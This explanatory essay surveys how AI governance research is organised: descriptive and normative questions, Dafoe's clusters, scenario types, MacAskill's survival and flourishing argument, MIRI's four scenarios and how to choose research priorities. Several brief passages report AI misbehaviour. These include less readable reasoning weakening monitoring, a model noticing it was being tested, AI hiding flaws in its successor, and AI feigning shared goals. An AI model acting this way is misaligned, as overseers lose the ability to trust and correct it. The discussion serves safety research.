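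Safety methods can also fail without a paradigm shift. Developers watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra somewhat harder to read than before. As pretraining improves, models can also do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so this safeguard could stop working.

Evidence of safety has similar limits. In an automated test of four Claude models that went through the same later training, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This is mildly encouraging for larger models built the same way, but offers little guidance about AI that learns differently. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

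The choice between the two kinds of work depends on how long today's method will last. Suppose a project tied to it will do 10 units of good if companies still use the method when advanced AI arrives, and nothing otherwise. A project that works for any AI will do 4 units either way. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a new method takes over, the first project is worth 10 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 5.9 units if AI arrives in five years, but only 3.5 if it arrives in ten. The two projects are worth the same if AI arrives in just under nine years. If a fifth of the first project's value would survive a change of method, it is worth more than the second if AI arrives within about 13 years.

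A constant yearly chance of 10 percent may be too optimistic, because AI that does AI research could find a new method quickly. If the chance rose to 50 percent a year, the first project would be worth only 2.5 units after two years. The change of method could also come at the worst time, just as AI was becoming too capable for people to correct.

But the AI that finds the new method will probably have been built with the old one. It can help people make its successor safe if they can trust it, but otherwise it may hide flaws in the successor or fail to notice them. This is a strong reason to focus most technical safety work on today's methods, even for someone who expects them to be replaced.

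Some protections would be useful whether a new model was a neural network or something nobody has thought of yet. These include secure computers, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one. They deserve funding whichever pathway seems most likely. Fundamental theory is less likely to succeed, but it needs few people and little computing power, and it would be most valuable after a paradigm shift, when much of the other technical work might no longer apply.

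## What will happen and what should happen

Researchers who study pathways try to work out how people could build advanced AI, but their findings can't settle what people should build it for. Even if researchers proved that large groups of AI agents will reach superintelligence first, governments would still have to decide who should own the agents and who should share the wealth the agents produce.

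"Will the United States and China agree to limit AI before 2030?" is a descriptive question, and we will be able to check the answer in 2030. "Should people in countries without AI companies get an equal share of the wealth from AI?" is a normative question, because it is about what would be just. Facts about taxes and growth are relevant to it, but two people could agree on every fact and still give different answers because one cares more about equality.

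Many questions are partly descriptive and partly normative. Suppose a researcher asks how states should share control of AI, given what they will accept. The options might be an agency in which each country has one vote, an agency with votes in proportion to population, and a joint American and Chinese authority. The researcher needs to know both which of these the great powers would accept (a descriptive question) and which is fairest (a normative one). The fairest option may have no chance of being adopted, and the easiest to agree on may be unfair to most of the world.

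### Dafoe's clusters

In his 2018 agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe divides the subject into three clusters, which he compares to parts of the work of building a new city.

| Cluster | In the city | Typical questions about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | Which abilities will come first? How much time and money will safety take? |
| AI politics | The conflicting aims of developers, residents and businesses | Will AI make dictatorships more stable? When would a state take control of AI research? |
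| Ideal governance | A master plan for the best city | Which values do people share? Which institutions would serve them? |

Researchers in the politics cluster start from existing rivalries and study where they lead. Those working on ideal governance ask what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe treats ideal governance separately because people can steer events better once they know where they want to go, and because rivals may cooperate more readily if they share an attractive goal.

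One problem in the third cluster is a conflict between security and autonomy. Stopping everyone from building dangerous AI might require central control of AI development or close surveillance of every project. Either would limit the freedom of people and states, so researchers would look for the least intrusive arrangement that still works. That arrangement would also have to withstand would-be dictators and oppressive majorities. Political scientists have long studied such problems, and Dafoe wanted to recruit them instead of redoing their work. In 2018 ideal governance was the least developed cluster, both in the agenda and in the field.

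The clusters don't separate facts from values completely. Whether independent courts prevent dictatorship is a factual question, but it belongs to ideal governance because anyone designing an institution needs the answer.

In his 2019 talk *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe added policy as a fourth heading, which he defined as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. The addition is useful because someone could know how AI will develop, how states will behave and what the best institutions would look like, and still not know what a government should do this year.

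One example from the talk is the "windfall clause", in which a company promises in advance to distribute to all of humanity any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. Suppose a company sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold by $100 billion. The promise has an expected cost of $100 million today, but once the company has earned the money, keeping the promise costs the full $100 billion. Companies should therefore be much more willing to make such a promise early.

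### From problems to proposals

*Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review, instead orders research by how close it is to action. Problem-clarifying work covers how AI may develop, who will build it and what makes it hard to govern. Option-identifying work covers who could influence AI and how, for example a government through controls on chip exports. Prescriptive work sets priorities and makes specific proposals, such as licences for AI companies, a pause in development or a new international institution.

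Prescriptive work differs from ideal governance because people can support the same proposal for different aims. Supporters of licensing AI companies, for example, may want to prevent extinction, protect jobs or keep their own country ahead. Maas includes lessons from ethics and political theory in the first stage, understanding the problem, alongside history and wargames. The order of the stages helps readers check whether a proposal rests on a sound view of the problem and the options. But Maas has no separate stage for deciding what the proposal should achieve, so people who disagree about the aim may not notice until they have to draft the law.

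Maas found more organised work on the problem than on concrete proposals. This fits Dafoe's remark five years earlier that ideal governance was the least developed cluster. But Maas estimates that the review covers at most about 70 percent of the work on many questions, partly because much of that work is unpublished, so the review may have missed some unpublished proposals.

### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

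Futures studies, the academic field that examines possible futures, has a similar distinction for scenarios. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what their users want to know.

| Kind of scenario | Question | Two types | How to judge one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | The likely course of events, or what follows if a particular event occurs | Compare it with what happens |
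| Explorative | What can happen? | Changes outside the user's control, or the results of the user's own choices | See whether it exposes weaknesses in a plan |
| Normative | How can we reach a target? | Adjusting the present system, or transforming it | Ask whether the target is worthwhile and the steps are believable |

"Normative" has a slightly different meaning here than in Dafoe's third cluster. A normative scenario starts from a target, but its writers don't have to defend the target. For example, a dictator's plan to stay in power for a thousand years would count as a normative scenario. Normative research in Dafoe's sense would include asking whether the target is a good one.

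*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a predictive scenario. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research while China tries to catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded it and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. They say they aimed for accuracy and were not recommending anything, and they hope the events don't happen. The year in the title was the one they considered most likely for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

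The scenario has two endings. The first was written without a particular outcome in mind. The second was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and was harder to write because it had to end well. The second is therefore closer to a normative scenario, although both have the same title and style. Having two endings doesn't mean that both are equally likely.

A predictive scenario has the advantage that people can check it. In February 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project published grades for the predictions about 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*.

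The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), was a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to both scenarios, explains that the writers had the United States make only good choices, while every other country had to behave believably, which includes trying to cheat when it would gain by doing so.

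This plan relies on descriptive estimates. One is that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Another is that a country that hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to develop a military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan has a deadline. If a secret project needed only three years, people with the same values would have to choose a different plan.

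The Foresight Institute published two reports under the name "AI Pathways" in August 2025. One describes a future of powerful "tool AI" that assists people but has little ability to act on its own. The other describes "d/acc", in which many independent groups develop technology, especially for defence. The writers, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, say they are exploring plausible futures, not prescribing a preferred one. They attached forecasting questions to milestones in each future.

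The reports are explorative in form, but values influenced which futures they cover. They come from the Existential Hope programme, and Petrini and Erkers chose tool AI partly because it might bring major benefits without the risks of AGI. That is a reasonable way to widen a debate, but someone who read only these two reports would get too optimistic a view of what could happen.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds five scenarios from six major uncertainties. It leaves out new British policies so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario. Van Notten (2003) treats "descriptive" and "normative" as two ends of a scale and finds that mixed scenarios are common. Writers of mixed scenarios can avoid confusion by marking which events they expect and which they merely want.

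### Surviving and flourishing

Most research on AI outcomes aims to prevent disasters. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough to produce a good future. A civilisation could be rich, peaceful and free of disease, yet still be far worse than it could have been because it runs on the labour of billions of digital minds that suffer.

MacAskill separates surviving from flourishing. Let *S* be the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Let *F* be how good the future will be on average if it does, as a share of the best future people could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is then

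*V* = *S* × *F*

For illustration, MacAskill sets *S* at 80 percent and *F* at 10 percent, which he says is close to his own view. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

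The last two rows of the next table show what happens if *F* is higher.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 2 percent | 72 percent | 36 |
| 95 percent | 5 percent | 0.25 percent | 90.25 percent | 361 |
| 80 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent | 4 |
| 80 percent | 90 percent | 18 percent | 8 percent | 0.4 |

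The argument therefore depends heavily on *F* being low. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target and that people are unlikely to aim at it accurately. One of their reasons is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. If so, a future that gets 70 percent of the way on each of six factors reaches only 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12 percent, of the best possible value. If value is the average of the factors, the same future reaches 70 percent. Forecasting cannot show which of these ways of judging a future is right, so *F* is partly a normative estimate.

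MacAskill adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated and so likely to go less well afterwards, which lowers the value of saving it. Work on flourishing may also be more neglected than work on survival, since nearly everyone already has a selfish reason to avoid disaster.

MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that work on flourishing may achieve little. If a project to prevent extinction removed 1 percent of the risk, it would add 0.02 percent of the best feasible value. If an equally expensive project closed 0.01 percent of the much larger gap in flourishing, it would add only 0.0072 percent. It would have to close about 0.028 percent of the gap to do as much good as the first project. MacAskill concludes that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

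He suggests that work on flourishing include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI good values as well as making it correctable, and deciding how to govern space and treat digital beings. Each of these also needs descriptive research. For instance, protecting digital beings effectively requires some idea of which AI systems might have experiences.

The Global Priorities Institute, which operated at Oxford from 2018 to 2025, included both kinds of question in its agenda on AI. The agenda covers catastrophic risk, the long-term course of civilisation, and digital minds. Under catastrophic risk, researchers would study how likely AI systems are to pretend to share people's goals, but also whether AI should follow human preferences or a moral theory, and what it should do when people's preferences conflict. The agenda also lists MacAskill's main question, whether to prioritise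 preventing extinction or improving the future after survival, as an open one.

Grouping questions by topic makes it easier to notice moral problems in technical plans. For example, if an AI system can be harmed, some methods of controlling it might violate its rights, and the agenda includes this among its questions about digital minds. An engineer who looked only at whether the methods worked could miss this. But a funder who wants to know whether the field needs more philosophers or more forecasters would find Dafoe's clusters easier to use.

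### Can anyone act on an ideal?

One objection to normative research is that people who write about ideals rarely have the power to carry them out. After the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* invited readers to test their policy proposals, one reader asked who would receive the results, since nobody on the blog ran a branch of government.

A reader of *AI 2040* objected more specifically that the scenario assumes American leaders will see AI and relations with China as a single problem by 2028, while politicians usually treat them as two. The reader also asked why a government facing voters who dislike AI companies would leave those companies in private hands. These descriptive objections to a normative plan are serious, because a plan that assumes wise leaders offers little guidance on how to persuade actual leaders.

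Dafoe partly anticipates this objection by requiring that ideal arrangements suit the interests of powerful groups and remain politically stable. The Baruch Plan failed the first condition. A plan that meets both could give rivals something to aim for even before they trust each other.

Suppose an ideal treaty would do 100 units of good but has a 2 percent chance of adoption, while a modest treaty would do 40 units and has a 30 percent chance. The ideal treaty has an expected value of 2 units and the modest one 12, so diplomats should spend most of their time on the modest one. But if publishing the ideal treaty helps them agree on a direction and raises the modest treaty's chance to 36 percent, this adds 2.4 units, which is more than the 2 units expected from the ideal treaty's own chance of adoption.

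Plans can also become useful suddenly. Astral Codex Ten quotes the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when people turn to whatever plausible plan is ready. Officials sometimes read such work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, though that doesn't mean he will act on it.

The AI Futures Project proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should test it by trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. If the story works only when companies ignore their profits or rivals never cheat, the policy needs more work.

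### Can values wait?

People may be able to settle their values later, with better AI advice, just as they can postpone some research questions. MacAskill accepts much of this. He thinks people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Existential risk would be very low, people with different moral views could thrive, and society would make major decisions carefully while many options were still open. Similarly, a student who hasn't chosen a career can pick subjects that keep several careers possible.

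But some choices about values can't wait that long. AI companies already have to decide how their models should behave when people's interests conflict. The Global Priorities Institute warns of "value lock-in", in which the values of advanced AI persist for a very long time. A mistaken theory of what makes a life go well could then cause harm for centuries. Failing to decide can also have lasting effects, for instance if whoever first reaches resources in space keeps them.

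Viatopia also depends on some values. People who are certain that their religion should govern the world may not want a society that keeps other options open, and would need a reason to accept one, such as the risk that a rival religion will win. Researchers can leave most details of a good future until later, but they need to work now on which options to keep open and how to persuade people who would rather close them.

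### Whose values?

A small group of researchers could mistake its own preferences for humanity's. The "AI Pathways" reports provide a minor example. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred tool AI, at least for the near term. A commenter on the announcement replied that only one of 39 people in his own Effective Altruism Forum survey had voted to ban AI agents. The results are compatible, because the survey question implied a permanent ban and the experts mostly saw tool AI as a temporary stage. But if the wording of a question can matter this much among people with similar interests, nobody should assume that the rest of the world shares the experts' view.

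Dafoe wants researchers to find out what publics, cultural groups, governments and companies want from AI, with help from scholars of religion, psychology and public opinion. He also suggests looking for principles that can change as people learn more about their own values. This approach makes it harder for researchers to impose their views, but the answers could still be wrong. Dafoe separates what people want from what they ought to want. If 70 percent of people opposed legal rights for digital minds, their opposition would affect whether a law could pass, but it would not show that digital minds can't suffer.

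Researchers' values influence which facts they look for, so they can't keep values out of their research by doing only descriptive work. It is more honest for them to state their values and show how their conclusions would change under different ones.

### Can the two kinds be separated?

Choosing which outcomes to study is itself a value judgement. Dafoe's agenda concentrates on extreme risks for reasons given in its preface: work on such risks is often urgent, markets are less likely to deal with them, and the intended readers care most about extreme stakes. Someone mainly concerned about poverty could have written an equally factual agenda on how AI might raise incomes in poor countries. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that neutral-sounding labels such as "near-term" and "long-term" can hide disagreements about what matters.

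A single term can mix facts and values. Dafoe defines "governance" descriptively as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, and normatively as a good set of such processes. A government that censors every critic has governance in the first sense but not in the second.

Forecasts can also change what they describe. If enough leaders believe that a race with China is inevitable, they may start one. *AI 2027* says it is not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but its readers may still react in ways that make the forecast more or less accurate.

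Values influence research on what will happen, but it is still useful to separate that research from the question of what should happen. Values can reasonably determine which question a researcher studies, as long as they don't determine the answer. For example, someone who fears dictatorship more than extinction has a good reason to study coups, but shouldn't report a 30 percent chance of a coup when the evidence supports 5 percent.

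In the 2019 talk, Dafoe illustrated the difference with a story from the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10 percent chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take every precaution. They could have agreed on the 10 percent and still disagreed about what to do. An experiment could settle whether a chain reaction was possible, but not how cautious to be before the result was known.

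### One finding under two sets of values

Suppose that AI carries a 20 percent risk of human extinction and that, if people survive, there is a 10 percent chance that the future will contain vast numbers of suffering digital minds. The overall chance of mass suffering is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent. Suppose also that a safety project would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that a welfare project would cut the risk of mass suffering after survival by a tenth.

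Researchers then discover that the risk of extinction is only 10 percent.

| | Before the finding | After the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk that the safety project removes | 2 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Risk of mass suffering that the welfare project removes | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |

The safety project is now worth half as much to someone who wants only to prevent extinction, and preventing pandemics might be a better use of their money. Someone who wants only to prevent suffering would value the welfare project an eighth more, because there are now more futures in which digital minds could exist.

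Most people care about both extinction and mass suffering. Suppose someone considers mass suffering 1.5 times as bad as extinction. Before the finding, the safety project is worth 2 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.7 units, because some of the futures it saves will contain mass suffering, and the welfare project is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. After the finding, the safety project is worth 1 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.85 and the welfare project 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. This person should switch from safety to welfare, although their values haven't changed. Someone who considers mass suffering only half as bad as extinction should stay with the safety project, which is worth 0.95 units after the finding, compared with 0.45 for the welfare project.

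MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority than preventing suffering, even though he estimates that bad things such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. He expects missed opportunities to be more common than the deliberate or careless creation of suffering, and he thinks the worst kinds of suffering are hard to prevent.

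The example also assumes that suffering ends if humanity does. But an AI system that replaced people might create digital minds that suffer, in which case the safety project would prevent suffering too. Whether the system would create such minds is a descriptive question. Someone who cares mainly about suffering may need the answer before deciding whether to fund AI safety, though it makes no difference to someone who cares only about human extinction.

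## Combining the divisions and choosing what to study

A funder choosing between safety and welfare projects needs a view on arrival dates, polarity and pathways as well as values. The obvious way to combine the four divisions is to put them in one grid and study each cell.

A grid that combines the divisions soon becomes too large to cover. Early or late arrival, one power or several, and four pathways make 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 futures, or 32 cells if researchers ask both descriptive and normative questions about each. Because the pathways can run in parallel, they form 15 combinations, which raises the totals to 60 futures and 120 cells. Only dozens of people do dedicated work on the subject, which would leave many cells unstudied.

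Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk) describes how Hua and Belfield handled this problem when they studied how well EU competition law would work as AI develops. Their variables, such as the speed of development and the number of leading developers, had 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, so they mostly considered each variable separately. Considering variables separately can mislead when they interact. For example, someone might generally prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but prefer the earlier date if making AI safe turned out to be easy.

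In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) started with 14 variables and 47 possible values, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take one person about 126 working years. They instead asked experts what they expected for each variable, then used a computer to find combinations that fitted together, which left four scenarios. Convergence Analysis points out that these four are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, and AI experts disagree widely.

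### How the divisions depend on one another

Some cells of the grid are much less likely than others. A fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome, with a single winner, more likely, because a project that is a few weeks ahead could gain years of progress before its rivals catch up. If fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and a unipolar outcome has an 80 percent chance after a fast takeoff and a 20 percent chance after a slow one, then the chance of a fast takeoff with a unipolar outcome is 40 percent, and the chance of a slow takeoff with a unipolar outcome is 10 percent.

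| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| Slow takeoff | 10 percent | 40 percent |

Someone who treated the two divisions as unrelated would give each cell a probability of 25 percent, and would overestimate by a factor of 2.5 the value of research on keeping peace between several powers during a fast takeoff. The strength of the link between the two divisions is uncertain, since it disappears in the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

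The date when advanced AI arrives also affects the other divisions. Today's methods, companies and states will probably still lead in 2028, but perhaps not in 2045. One detailed scenario may therefore be enough to plan for very early arrival, while planning for late arrival requires several.

Such links make some research more useful. In the table, learning that takeoff will be fast raises the chance of a unipolar outcome from 50 to 80 percent, so a good study of takeoff speed would also help people who care only about polarity.

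### Four whole scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and uses them, rather than a grid, to organise about 400 research questions.

- Off Switch and Halt: countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They then use this "Off Switch" to stop dangerous AI development, perhaps for decades.
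- US National Project: the American government takes charge of AI development, keeps the technology from its rivals, and probably tries to build superintelligence first. If it succeeded, it could use its lead to dominate other countries.
- Light-Touch: private companies go on developing AI with little government intervention. The team thought this described the world in May 2025.
- Threat of Sabotage: great powers threaten to disrupt any rival project that goes too far, for example with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, so everyone keeps their AI fairly weak.

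Each scenario combines several features that a grid would separate. In the US National Project, for instance, a state is in charge, AI may automate AI research, and the aim is a unipolar outcome. The team then rated the level of each major risk in each scenario.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad values or regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
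| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team favours the Off Switch and Halt. It argues that nobody knows how to give advanced AI the right goals, that learning how may take decades, and that a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction no matter who built it. If so, winning the race is about as bad as losing it, and only a long halt gives researchers enough time. The team calls the other three strategies reckless. But it accepts that a halt has too little political support today, so it mainly asks governments to build the Off Switch so that a halt remains possible.

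Even the favoured scenario has a medium risk of locking in a bad regime. The team hopes that a treaty with equal obligations for every country would prevent abuse. But Bostrom's argument about weapons treaties also applies here, because an agency that can shut down any country's AI projects would itself be very powerful.

Readers who reject the team's premises should not rely on its ratings. Someone who expects alignment to be easy, for example, would lower the first rating for Light-Touch from high to low.

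Many of the questions would still be useful to that reader. The team lists its 18 most important questions and marks the scenarios in which each is useful. Six are useful in all four scenarios, including how much computing power frontier AI needs, how to protect secret algorithms, and what governments and companies should do in an AI emergency.

Another of the six is how to measure the American lead over China. In the Halt scenario, the United States could pause first and negotiate afterwards if its lead were large, but both countries would have to pause together if it were small. In the National Project scenario, measuring the lead helps researchers judge whether the United States could win the race.

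Questions written for one scenario can also be useful to people who prefer another. Threat of Sabotage is stable only if

detection time + sabotage time < breakout time

where breakout time is how long a country needs to develop dangerous AI in secret. If detection takes four months and sabotage two, a breakout time of twelve months leaves a wide margin. If AI that does AI research cuts the breakout time to five months, the threat comes too late. Someone who thinks a halt is politically hopeless could still study how to lengthen breakout times, for instance through a treaty to dismantle some data centres. That would also make a halt easier to enforce.

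The team's premises affected how much space it gave each topic. The team doubts that defensive technology can protect people from the worst weapons AI could help create, so it lists few questions about defence. People who are more hopeful about defence will have to add to the list.

The team expects reality to be a mix of the four scenarios, and it includes questions about moving between them, such as what would persuade the leaders of a national project that their strategy had become too dangerous. These questions have no obvious place in a grid of fixed outcomes.

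### Which futures deserve the most work

The MIRI team says it concentrated on the Halt because of both the likelihood of the scenarios and how much it thinks work in each could reduce risk. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, describes the same approach more generally. The value of working on a possible future is roughly its probability multiplied by its leverage, meaning how much better the work would make that future. Four things raise leverage:

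- Foreseeability: people can plan better for a future they can picture in some detail.
- Control: they have more influence over some futures than others, for example because they know the companies involved.
- Neglect: extra work achieves more where few others are working.
- Closeness to a tipping point: work matters most when success and failure are about equally likely.

Human-level AI in 2050 is a better subject for research today than human-level AI in the year 3000, because it is easier to foresee and influence, and because many later generations could do the research on AI in the year 3000.

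To illustrate the tipping point, suppose a project multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Chance of success without the project | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.5 points |
| 10 percent | 14.3 percent | 4.3 points |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 10 points |
| 90 percent | 93.1 percent | 3.1 points |

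If a future has a 20 percent probability and a 50 percent chance of going well, and the project raises that chance by 10 percentage points, it adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 points to the overall chance of success. If a future has a 60 percent probability but will very likely go well anyway, and the project raises its chance of going well by 3.1 points, it adds 0.6 × 3.1 = 1.9 points overall. The first future is a third as likely but deserves about as much work.

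Stein-Perlman tentatively gives extra weight to scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early, because they are easier to foresee and influence and leave less time for others to help. Cotton-Barratt's model also supports giving these scenarios more weight, for a similar reason, provided that work done now does not attract much more work later.

These factors are hard to estimate. Stein-Perlman admits being confused about the chance of success in different futures, and an error in that estimate can reverse a ranking. In the example, if the real chance of success in the less likely future were 1 percent, the project would add only 0.1 points. The factors can also conflict. The public would have less time to react to a fast takeoff, so preparing for one is more neglected, but a fast takeoff also gives less warning and may be harder to influence.

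Returns diminish as more people study the same future, so Stein-Perlman wants the field as a whole to spread its effort instead of working only on the top-ranked future, even if the ranking is good. He also warns that the method treats research as fully effective in one future and useless in the others, which is rarely true. For instance, a study of how governments respond to technological disasters would be useful in many futures.

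### A vote on what matters most

Before weighting futures, researchers have to decide which differences between them are important. In *Poll*, Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021) asked LessWrong readers to suggest the variables that matter most for predicting and influencing how AI goes, and to vote on one another's suggestions. They received 28 answers.

| Variable | Score |
|---|---|
| Alignment tax: how much harder it is to build aligned AI than unaligned AI | 18 |
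| Whether one organisation or several control advanced AI | 10 |
| Whether data, computing power or ideas limit progress | 8 |
| Whether the people who matter believe that AI is a serious existential risk | 8 |
| When advanced AI arrives | 4 |
| How fast takeoff is | 3 |

Polarity came second. Kokotajlo had always considered it "uncontroversially important" and was surprised when the suggestion lost votes at first. It then received strong votes in favour, and he concluded that it was controversial after all.

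Kokotajlo had suggested polarity partly because AI systems that bargain well matter more in a multipolar world. He guessed that some readers voted against the suggestion early on because they thought the main task was to reduce the alignment tax, which works the same way with one power or several. Both points can be right, since polarity may be very important for choosing some research projects and almost irrelevant for others.

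The scores are weak evidence about what experts thought. A few votes could change the order, and the voters were whoever happened to visit the page. One reader added six variables five days after the poll opened, and all six scored 1, perhaps because few people were still voting.

People still disagree about polarity. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked whether competition in multipolar worlds would destroy more than 90 percent of the value that would otherwise survive. One commenter strongly agreed, and another thought that extreme suffering was far more likely in a multipolar world. Both comments contrast with *The polarity problem*, which favours several AI systems because some of them would probably be aligned. Ozzie Gooen doubted that polarity was the main issue, commenting that sensible rivals could have AI systems negotiate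 for them and that the big question was who would control these worlds.

### Bet, hedge or find out first

A hypothetical example shows how much a disagreement about polarity can matter to a funder. A foundation can fund only one of three projects, and the table shows how much good each would do.

| Project | Multipolar world | Unipolar world |
|---|---|---|
| Research on bargaining between AI systems | 10 | 0 |
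| Research on restraining a sole controller | 2 | 12 |
| A general project, such as better computer security | 6 | 6 |

If *p* is the chance of a multipolar world, the expected payoffs are

- bargaining: 10*p*
- restraint: 2*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 − 10*p*
- general project: 6

All three are worth 6 when *p* is 60 percent. The foundation should fund bargaining if *p* is higher and restraint if it is lower. The general project is never worth more than both of the others, but it is always worth at least 6.

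| Chance of a multipolar world | Bargaining | Restraint | General project | If the foundation knew the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3 | 9 | 6 | 11.4 |
| 60 percent | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10.8 |
| 80 percent | 8 | 4 | 6 | 10.4 |

Bargaining is conditional research, because it does good only in a multipolar world. Restraint is mostly conditional too, since it does six times as much good in a unipolar world as in a multipolar one. The general project is robust research, which suits a foundation that doesn't trust its own probabilities or must achieve something in either world. If the general project's value rose slightly, from 6 to 7, it would be the best choice for a very uncertain foundation, one that put *p* between 50 and 70 percent.

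Conditional projects can also provide safety if the foundation divides its money. Splitting it equally between bargaining and restraint gives (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 in a multipolar world and (0 + 12) / 2 = 6 in a unipolar one, which is as safe as the general project. The mixture is better if returns diminish. For example, if half the money buys 70 percent of each project's results, the foundation gets 8.4 in either world. Individual researchers often have to choose one specialty, but a field can be robust even if most of its members do conditional research.

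The last column of the table shows the foundation's expected payoff if it learned the answer before choosing. At 60 percent, it would fund bargaining six times out of ten and restraint four times out of ten, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8. Settling the question is worth 4.8 units, nearly as much as any of the projects. At 30 or 80 percent it is worth only 2.4, because the foundation would more often have made the right choice without the answer.

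No study of the future will give a certain answer, but one that is right 80 percent of the time in either kind of world would still raise the expected payoff from 6 to 8.9. If payoffs are proportional to spending, the foundation could use up to about 32 percent of its budget on such a study before it would do better to pick a project without one.

However, a study that takes five years can't help the foundation with a choice it has to make within two. Nor does the study help if the foundation would fund the same project whatever the result.

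Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have used forecasts too little, partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend asking conditional questions. A government deciding whether to share AI technology with its allies would learn little from a forecast that a multipolar world is 60 percent likely. It would learn more from a forecast that the chance is 70 percent if it shares the technology and 45 percent if it doesn't.

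Sarma and colleagues also advise planners to prepare for difficult scenarios, not only comfortable ones. They think the resulting tools often work in easier conditions too. Research that starts from one alarming future can therefore be robust. For example, an emergency plan for a sudden loss of control over an AI system would probably also help with an ordinary cyberattack.

### Starting from threats or successes

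Some agendas start with a disaster instead of a division of futures. This approach, called threat modelling, describes step by step how the disaster could happen and looks for a step that people could block. For example, a terrorist who used AI to design a virus would still have to obtain the DNA, grow the virus and release it. Monitoring DNA synthesis could stop some attacks when the terrorist tries to obtain the DNA. This monitoring would be useful in 2028 or 2045, and with one great power or several. Someone who worked only with the four divisions could easily miss it, because it doesn't belong to any particular cell of the grid.

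Convergence Analysis describes a common classification of threats into malicious use, races between developers, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that act against people. Many of the disasters on such lists would not permanently ruin humanity's future, but they can still affect existential risk. Misinformation could leave a society less able to deal with a more serious threat, and a limited accident could frighten governments into acting before a worse one happens.

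A researcher can also start with success and work backwards to what would have to be true for it to happen. Researchers call the result a theory of victory. Convergence Analysis thinks it is easier to design a plan that reaches one good outcome than a plan that avoids a long list of bad ones, but finds much less published work of this kind.

One suggestion is that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide people's actions, and keep reducing the risk over time. If a plan holds the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 63 percent. If the risk starts at 1 percent but falls by a twentieth each year, the total chance never exceeds about 18 percent. The four divisions give no reason to prefer either plan, because they describe possible futures without defining what would count as getting through safely.

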